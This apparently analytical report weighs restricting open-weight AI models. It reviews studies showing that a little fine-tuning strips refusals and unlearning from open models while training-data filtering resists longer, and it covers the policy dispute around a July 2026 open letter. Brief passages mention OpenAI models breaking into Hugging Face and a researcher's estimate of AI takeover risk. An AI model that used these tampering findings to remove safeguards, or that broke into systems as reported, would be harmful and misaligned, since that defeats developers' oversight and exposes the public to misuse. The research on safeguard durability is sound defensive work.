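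The formula also leaves out people who never switch. The users in Anthropic's cases kept returning to Claude even though open-weight models were free to download. If a quarter of the attackers in the starting case did the same after an equivalent open-weight model appeared, the restriction would still avert 0.06 successes a month, or 0.72 over the following year. That is more than half the number it averted during the lag.

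Closed developers also keep releasing better models. If they stay five months ahead and restrict every new model, they can keep withholding the most recent five months of progress. Anyone with the hardware can use the older capabilities, which will provide more help over time even if the lag never changes.

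## Which safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Once a developer publishes a model, it can rely only on safeguards in the weights. Most of these suppress an ability that the model still has, and a little fine-tuning brings the ability back. Safeguards last much longer when the developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never gains the ability. In the most thorough test of this approach, models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, but they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them.

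### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. Later training mostly changes how the model uses that knowledge. A model that refuses a question about a virus may therefore still contain the answer, and someone who fine-tunes it only has to remove the refusal. If the model never learned the answer, they have to train it on the subject, which takes a lot of suitable text.

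*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) demonstrated the difference by fine-tuning models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. Models that had learned about dangerous biology before being trained to suppress it soon began answering questions about it again. The articles couldn't have taught them the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Models that had never seen material on dangerous biology did not improve.

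Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps. Each step runs a batch of text through the model and slightly adjusts the weights. Batches differ in size, so step counts from different studies aren't comparable. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps covered about 300 million tokens, while *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) covered 92 million in 350 steps. Token counts are a better guide, though the relevance of the text also matters.

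### Filters and refusal training

A filter that comes alongside the weights has no tamper resistance, because users can run the model without it. Refusal training at least changes the weights. The developer collects dangerous requests, pairs each with a refusal and trains the model to make the refusals more likely. In the simplest version, training minimises

loss = −log(probability of the refusal, given the request),

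averaged over all the examples. This rewards the model for declining, but does nothing to remove what it would otherwise have said. The main cost to ordinary users is that the model also declines some harmless requests.

A small amount of fine-tuning is enough to reverse refusal training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made a model answer dangerous requests. Many people don't need to do the fine-tuning themselves. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models online that others have already altered to disable their safeguards.

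*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of refusals. It tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. The study used nine kinds of tampering. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusals by accident. Six were fine-tuning on harmful data, and one interfered with the model's internal calculations while it ran.

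A badly set up attack can make a defence look strong, so for each model and each kind of tampering, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. The researchers also discarded any altered model that had lost more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because tampering could produce models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to be useful. One Qwen model's score fell from 59% to 18% when they pursued harmfulness alone.

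All 21 models failed against at least one kind of tampering. Hossain and colleagues scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Each model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74, and models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in preliminary tests, where one with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

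These scores measure how readily a model answers many kinds of harmful requests. They don't show that the answers would help anyone build a weapon, and a small model with no refusals may have little dangerous knowledge. The results mean that an open-weight model's refusals provide almost no protection against someone prepared to alter it.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that is meant to erase a subject from a finished model. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, works on the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. The researchers compare this activity with the original model's and minimise

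loss = change in activity on harmless text + similarity to the original activity on dangerous text.

The first part protects useful abilities, while the second scrambles the way the model processes the dangerous subject.

In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, before any tampering, circuit breaking suppressed dangerous biology knowledge about as well as data filtering did, with similarly small losses of general knowledge. But fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles removed this suppression in the circuit-broken model but not in the filtered one.

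Other unlearning methods have done little better. Shilov and colleagues used RMU to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and the model regained its original ability after 13 million tokens of fine-tuning. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues mostly reversed another method with about half a million tokens. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers often report that their own defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples or more. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. More resistant methods tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

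O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace dangerous knowledge with false information. They had Claude rewrite biology papers to make their contents wrong, then trained models on the altered papers. This often increased the models' scores on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

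### Training against simulated attacks

A developer can also prepare a model for tampering by simulating it during training. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will be harder to corrupt. In general terms, this minimises

harm done by the model after a simulated attack + λ × loss of useful ability,

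where λ is a number that sets how much weight to give to usefulness. TAR, the best-known method of this kind, simulates a new attack for every adjustment. This makes training expensive, so developers can afford to simulate only short attacks, and a real attacker can simply train for longer.

Hossain and colleagues' results for three versions of the same Llama model illustrate the cost. CRL is an extension of circuit breaking.

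| Version of the model | Worst harmfulness after tampering (0 to 1) | General knowledge score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | About 45% |
| Hardened with CRL | 0.87 | About 45% |
| Hardened with TAR | 0.76 | About 18% |

TAR reduced the harm somewhat but also removed most of the model's usefulness. The model's score fell by 27 percentage points, about 8 of them because it didn't follow the required answer format and the rest because its answers were wrong.

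Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did work against a much weaker attack. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster, it cut the weaker attack's harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but the full-strength attack still scored at least 0.82. Such defences may help a company avoid damaging its own model's refusals by accident, but they offer little protection against someone trying to remove those refusals.

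A different approach, SEAM, adjusts the model's weights so that any later change to them that improves harmful answers makes useful ones worse, which should leave the attacker with a broken model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reported that simple, well-known attacks succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time against models protected by TAR or SEAM.

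A newer method called PATCHER reduces the computation needed to simulate long attacks by calculating how a long attack would shift the weights, then reusing that shift for many adjustments instead of simulating a new attack each time. Its developers, mainly at Tsinghua University, report that it cut the success rate of harmful fine-tuning by 53% to 68% compared with the next best method on three sets of test questions.

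Those figures come from attacks with a single harmful dataset. On one set of questions, the success rate fell from 56% to 18%. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on a different harmful dataset, the rate on the same questions fell only from 76% to 71%. The "next best method" behind the headline figures was ordinary refusal training, which had done better than three earlier specialised defences, including TAR. PATCHER is probably an improvement, but its main tests used a model with only 1.5 billion weights, and its developers ran the attacks themselves.

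### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learns dangerous biology is harder to corrupt. The team came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, so the team's main members weren't selling a closed alternative. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text.

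The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms typical of dangerous biology, which another AI model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A classifier then checked the rest and removed those it flagged as dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

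The researchers erred on the side of removing too much. For most of the training data, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the total. They used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, in a looser version of the filter. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier was set to catch 98% of dangerous documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

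To avoid working with hazardous information, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

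The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers related to the missing subject. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards. They were also the most resistant in every other tampering test except an attack on the model's internal calculations, which raised scores on the multiple-choice version but failed on the harder one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack improved the model's guessing rather than its knowledge.

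Resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a large improvement but still a low barrier. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which a small company or a graduate student could rent. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good text to train on may be a bigger obstacle. The researchers who created the public biology questions and accompanying documents reported spending more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

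If so, filtering protects best against novices, who would struggle to choose the right papers. That protection no longer holds if a more capable group restores the missing knowledge and publishes the altered model.

### When someone supplies the missing information

A model can use information in its prompt even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. An AI agent that can search the internet could find such papers without the user's help.

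Circuit breaking partly filled this gap. Filtered models also trained with circuit breaking failed to answer even when given the summary, and they resisted several other attacks better than models with either safeguard alone. But none of the models resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model may add little. This is persuasive for a single fact but less so for a long project, in which the user has to know what to look for and how the pieces fit together. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues expect that the same may be true of models. They know of no test on realistic tasks that compares a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search tool to a model that has the knowledge. Until somebody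 runs one, it isn't clear how much filtering protects against an agent connected to the internet.

### Evo 2 and other biological models

Some developers of specialised biological models also filter their training data. Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, predicts the next letter in a genetic sequence. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. As they had hoped, the resulting model was poor at predicting how mutations affect these viruses.

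In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether that safeguard survives fine-tuning, using the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on a group of related viruses but left out one species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted that species' genetic sequence about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training.

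The recovered knowledge did not generalize far. When the researchers held out a whole genus (a group of related species), 1,000 fine-tuning steps improved the model's predictions by only about 20% in one virus family. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Wei and colleagues also compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between them from 0.034 to 0.164, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. That was close to the result for a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. But they got almost the same correlation, 0.159, without fine-tuning, by using Evo 2's internal calculations instead of its ordinary output. Those calculations also gave some indication of how lethal different influenza strains were in mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46 on a different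 measure.

Evo 2 therefore had relevant knowledge even though its makers had removed the data on that subject. This is probably because viruses use the same genetic code as the cells they infect and build proteins from the same materials, so a model can learn many of the rules from other organisms. This overlap makes it harder to keep a subject out of a model by removing only the documents or sequences explicitly about it.

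Wei and colleagues do not think Evo 2 poses a real-world threat in its current form. The correlations for mutations are low even in the unfiltered model, so there was little ability to recover. The influenza result is based on 369 records for a single type of virus. A better model with the same gap in its data could be more worrying, because someone might recover much more ability from it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts

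Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but every additional version would need its own training run. Modular training is meant to produce both versions from a single run by keeping the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete.

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, reserved a small share of a model's weights for biology. When the model processed a biology article during training, only the reserved weights changed. When it processed text clearly about something else, they switched the reserved weights off so the rest of the model learned to work without them. On unsorted text, all the weights could change. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

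Researchers tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on biology text. They compared how much of that text each version needed to match a model with no knowledge removed.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
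| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved weights, then deletion | 92 million tokens |

The reserved weights were as durable as the strictest filter and left the model with more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. However, the model needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

This method is also less affected than filtering by mistakes in sorting the data. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine the Spanish to the reserved weights. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unmarked. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from this text as an ordinary model would from about 1 million tokens, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The effect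 arose because the reserved weights absorbed most of the unmarked text once they had begun to specialise in Spanish.

Roland and colleagues, at the software company AE Studio and at Anthropic, developed a more flexible version called GRAM. Each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. Its output is

core + m₁ × virology module + m₂ × cybersecurity module + …,

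where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Virology text always changes the virology module, but in the main experiment it changed the core only half the time. One training run can therefore supply many versions of a model. A developer could switch on virology for a vaccine laboratory, cybersecurity for a bank and neither for the public.

The main experiment used an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language. With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on data with the subject filtered out, and it kept nearly all its other abilities. Training five filtered models would have taken five times as much computing power.

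Roland and colleagues express how much a model still knows about a subject as a fraction of ordinary training. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as a normal model does 60% of the way through its training. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Even 0.60 is far from complete ignorance, partly because learning English alone teaches small models a lot about any technical text.

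GRAM's durability is less certain than the comparison with filtering suggests. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing subjects with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that an attacker with much more text could recover part of the knowledge, as with filtering. They also don't know how well the modules would work after refusal training and the other stages that turn a raw model into a chatbot.

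In a July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models and called this research promising for their safety. Anthropic helped develop the method and has its own use for it, since modules would suit the trusted access it already sells. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer would have to delete the dangerous modules, because anyone who downloaded them could switch them on. Someone who stole the complete model from a closed developer would also get those modules.

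GRAM has to be part of a model from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to add something similar to a finished mixture-of-experts model, which contains many parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. The developer trains new dangerous knowledge into a few chosen experts, while training the others to handle general text without them. The method relies on the dangerous knowledge in the original experts fading during this training. If some of it stays, deleting the chosen experts would leave it in the model, the same weakness that has undermined other attempts at unlearning.

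### Why weapons engineering is harder to leave out

None of these studies tried to remove knowledge of weapons engineering from a model, but their results suggest that it would be much harder to remove than dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues compared their success with other studies in which filtering out toxic text had failed to make models reliably better behaved. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not on tendencies such as rudeness, which require no particular facts.

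The details of how to grow a certain pathogen are precise and appear in few places, but guidance software depends mostly on the mathematics and programming it shares with civilian machines. A model can learn these skills from textbooks, free autopilot code and ordinary programs, and filtering out all of those would probably make it worse at mathematics and programming in general. Removing only documents about missiles would leave the skills in place, much as Evo 2 learned about viruses from other organisms.

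Roland and colleagues came closest to a test when they confined one programming skill, Lisp, to a removable module. But a model without Lisp can still program in other languages. To keep a model from writing guidance software, a developer would have to separate one use of programming from all the others, even though the code may be nearly identical. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a dangerous ability may be impossible to separate from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Casper and colleagues call this an open question for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

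Information supplied by the user is also a bigger problem in engineering. A user can give the model a description of the vehicle, the sensor manuals and the results of a test flight. In Anthropic's simulated drone tests, models improved their code by studying data from earlier launches. A filter can't remove that ability without making the model useless for ordinary engineering.

Some weapons knowledge may still be narrow enough to filter. Explosives recipes, nerve agent production methods and warhead designs consist largely of specific facts that few civilians need, so a developer could probably remove many of them without making the model much less useful, though the underlying chemistry would remain. Filtering these facts would do little to stop someone who already has an explosive and wants help steering it to a target.

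### Evidence from larger models

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were not trained as chatbots and performed worse than other models of their size. The main evidence from a larger model comes from gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered its training data, but according to Casper and colleagues, the filtering proved ineffective in the company's own worst-case test. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so it is hard to tell whether filtering works less well on larger models or whether OpenAI's filter was too weak.

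Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and compared ordinary models with versions that kept virology but lacked cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. As the models grew, these versions fell further behind on the three missing subjects but stayed close on virology and general text. The missing subjects also became harder to restore by fine-tuning. But the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens, even though the larger ones had seen far more text in training. An attacker would probably use more text on a larger model. The researchers trained each version only once at the two largest sizes, so chance could have affected those results.

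Larger models might also need stricter filters because they learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted training data, which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If dangerous knowledge works the same way, a filter that misses one document in a hundred could be adequate for a small model but let through too many for a model trained on a hundred times as much text. Shilov and colleagues found that their reserved weights leaked less as models grew, but the largest model in that test had 64 million weights. Settling the question would require training a leading model twice, with and without the dangerous text, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars each time.

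## What would be lost by restricting open-weight models?

Restricting open-weight models would make AI more expensive for many users, end some research that depends on the weights, and leave more decisions to a few companies and the governments that regulate them. These losses would be smaller if the restriction covered only models with dangerous abilities. But people who defend computer networks want those models, so such a restriction would hurt them more than it would hurt people who defend against biological attack.

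### The open letter of 24 July 2026

On 24 July 2026, about a week after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft urged US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories that day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) recorded 235 by 2 August, and a later version of the letter lists about 270. OpenAI and Google signed over the first weekend, but Anthropic did not.

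The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition is still the wrong response because open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier.

The evidence that open models cost less is fairly good. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech studied OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, from May to September 2025. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that open models cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens and closed ones $1.86, while the open models scored about 90% as high on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that users worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model was better than the closed one they were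 using. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.

Users have not yet made most of that saving, since closed models still processed nearly 80% of the tokens. The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching. Restricting only the most capable open-weight models would lose much less than $25 billion, because older models can still do routine work such as summarising documents.

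Open-weight models also let people keep their data private. A software company can use one to check code that it isn't allowed to share, though *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that the company then has to pay for computing and engineers. AISI adds that the supplier of an open-weight model can't change or withdraw it once a customer depends on it.

Researchers outside the AI companies need weights to study a model's internal calculations or retrain it. The studies of tamper resistance described earlier used either published models or ones the researchers had trained themselves. Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own at Cornell University. He also works for Google DeepMind. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, made a similar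 point in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* and worried in particular about losing access to Chinese models.

### Power in a few companies

The signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because the US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals, and it couldn't practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service. The Next Web reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the British government later began to assess how losing access to American models would affect the country. No government can switch off a model that people have already downloaded, which protects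 legitimate users such as British hospitals but also protects weapon makers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that AI tends to concentrate power but thinks open weights do little about it. Models improve with the computing power spent on them, so in his view open weights merely shift power to whoever has the most chips (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). This is only partly right, because a university or medium-sized company could rent the eight processors needed to run Kimi K3, though it could never afford to train such a model. Open weights therefore spread the use of powerful models much more widely than the ability to make them.

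The supply of new open-weight models still depends on a few developers. Artzi points out that volunteers can write open-source software, but somebody has to pay for the hardware and energy to train a model. He suspects that Chinese industrial policy supports some of the developers. If they stopped publishing, users would keep the models they had but fall behind, so open weights are a weaker check on the closed companies than the letter implies.

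### Amodei's reply and the charge of self-interest

Amodei replied to the letter in a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed barring US businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition.

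Amodei disagrees with the signatories about safety. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find and fix weaknesses in open models. He thinks it at least as likely that wide access helps attackers more. In biology, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He wants developers to test models before release rather than assume which side would benefit more.

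Critics had accused Anthropic of protecting its business before Amodei replied. The investor Bill Gurley said open weights compete with the company's economic strategy. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, accused it of trying to "kneecap open source". In August Sacks repeated his charge that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture by using fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. According to Kahn, Amodei answered that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. But such exemptions would not help an open-weight developer large enough to compete with Anthropic.

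Anthropic would gain if its customers lost a cheaper alternative, but Amodei rejects the ban that would benefit the company most directly, and admits that it would protect American AI companies from competition. The signatories have interests too. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models. OpenAI has reportedly continued to lobby against open weights since signing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Because both sides have money at stake, the companies' motives are a poor guide to whether attackers or defenders gain more.

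The Next Web makes the better criticism that Anthropic had used one of the letter's arguments itself. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company objected that other models, including GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model that it could monitor and withdraw, which is very different from publishing a model's weights. But the argument that restricting one model achieves little when others match it applies equally to open-weight models.

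### Accidents inside closed laboratories

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, replied to Amodei that open-weight models are the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff test a new model or when someone with access misuses it. He gives the example of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. According to Kahn, OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls.

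Sanfilippo also thinks leaks are more dangerous than releases. One employee could leak the strongest closed model before anyone had time to prepare. Developers usually publish open weights only after testing the model, and after similar closed models have been on sale for some time.

He is probably right about accidents, because the newest and strongest models exist first in closed laboratories. But an accident during testing is a different danger from a stranger using a model to design a weapon. A leak would help that stranger as much as a release would, but a leak may never happen, while publishing the weights guarantees access. His argument supports guarding closed laboratories better, but it gives little reason to worry less about what they or anyone else might publish.

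Sanfilippo's deeper objection is that a few chief executives are making choices for humanity that nobody selected them to make. He wants a joint safety organisation, recognised by governments, to judge whether models are safe. He also points to the people who would die of diseases that slower progress leaves uncured. That loss is real but hard to attribute to a restriction on open weights, since closed models can also do medical research.

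### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Attackers and defenders both use models to find flaws in software. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to fix all of them and keep the system running. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling of experts which suggests that attackers may gain more, at least in the short term. But a defender who finds a flaw can fix it permanently and send the fix to everyone who uses the software. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) adds that AI agents could test the security of organisations that can't afford human testers.

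*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared how well AI agents attacked and defended computers in live contests. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if the service kept running, they found no statistically significant difference between the two. But the contests put both sides under the same constraints, whereas real defenders are often slower, and hospitals in particular can take a long time to install software fixes.

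Attackers are already using open-weight models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have also retrained open models for their own purposes. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks in their tests.

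The attacks relied on known kinds of weakness, which defenders can fix if they find them in time. Closed companies give their best tools to vetted defenders, but volunteers who maintain free software may not qualify. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in. Restricting open weights would therefore take useful tools from defenders, unless closed companies gave many more of them trusted access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and notes that the answer depends partly on such choices about access.

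**Biology.** No one can protect people from a virus by sending out a software update. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, which generally favours openness, raises the concern that attackers will outpace defenders because human bodies are "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Much of that time went on trials and manufacturing, and a better model would speed up only part of the process. Most vaccine developers also belong to institutions that could qualify for trusted access to a closed model, so open weights add less to defence in biology than in cybersecurity. Restricting them would mainly hurt laboratories in countries that the closed-model companies don't serve.

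Amodei's view of the attacker is less certain than his view of the defender. The laboratory trial with novices described earlier found no significant benefit on its main measure, and nobody has shown that a newer model lets an amateur make a pandemic virus quickly. The slowness of the defence still matters, because even a small gain for attackers could lead to many deaths before a vaccine arrives.

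**Conventional weapons.** The signatories and Amodei hardly discuss this balance. Amodei mentions drones only as something an authoritarian state could build with a secretly trained model, and no rule about open weights would prevent that. Without direct evidence, the answer has to be inferred from what each side needs.

Two opposing armies could both use a capable model, since the same mathematics steers missiles and interceptors. A country without its own AI industry would gain most from open weights, because a foreign government can cut off its access to closed models. But an airport or power station also needs sensors and a physical means of stopping a drone, and many countries forbid it to jam drones or shoot them down. A small group that wants to attack the power station may lack only programming skill, which a model could supply. So open weights probably favour attackers when the targets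 are civilian, and make less difference between states that can build or buy models anyway.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the cost in lives

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tries to estimate the harm from releasing an open-weight model that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. By amateurs he means people with basic technical training, such as a science degree. He compares the release with a situation where only closed models have this ability and their safeguards work well.

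Greenblatt's estimate is about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, which averages many years without an attack and a few catastrophic ones. He assumes that the release would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, and that Covid-19 killed about 30 million people. With exactly 0.1 points, the result is

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

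The other 70,000 depend on the size of "somewhat more" and on the chance of something much worse, such as a deadlier virus or one attack that inspires many others. Greenblatt gives no figures for either. One reader objected that terrorists rarely try to cause as much damage as they could. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential attackers, but thought a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify his estimate.

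Two other studies tried to measure the effect of AI on biological risk, though neither isolates the effect of publishing weights. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Luca Righetti, 2025) estimated the risk from individuals and very small groups if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute) surveyed 46 experts about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Its figures in the table assume that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

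| Estimate | Change in the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Up by somewhat more than 0.1 points | About 100,000 |
| Righetti | From 0.15% to 1.0% | About 12,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers | From 0.1% to 0.6% | About 6,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | From 0.3% to 1.5% | No estimate |

Righetti expects a larger rise in the chance of an epidemic than Greenblatt does, but his central estimate of the deaths in each epidemic is only 2.5 million. He puts the total with AI help, including the risk that already exists, at anywhere from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year.

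The experts in the survey put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models also had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The survey combined these measures, so it doesn't show how much closing the weights would achieve alone.

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the annual harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large, and Nagle and Yue's estimate of a possible $25 billion saving supports him. Under Righetti's estimate of 12,000 deaths, the harm would be only $12 billion to $120 billion, so the saving might exceed it. The saving could also be larger now, because Nagle and Yue assumed that the whole market was worth about $35 billion, and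 by August 2026 Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year. However, much of the saving would be a transfer from closed companies to their customers rather than new wealth.

### Why Greenblatt still doesn't oppose release

Greenblatt thinks that releasing such a model would probably do more good than harm, because he worries most about much more powerful AI systems escaping human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights let independent safety researchers retrain models and study how they work internally, and also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

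Greenblatt doesn't calculate how much open weights reduce the risk of takeover, but on his assumptions even a tiny reduction would be enough to offset the harm from open release. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open release would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced that total by one part in 16,000. An increase of the same size would double the harm, and Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could increase the total by helping more people develop stronger AI.

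The benefit to safety research is also uncertain. A reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, restricting only the most capable models would do little harm to safety research. Greenblatt answered that some researchers used models with 70 billion weights and predicted that they would move to larger ones, but he agreed that further releases might not matter.

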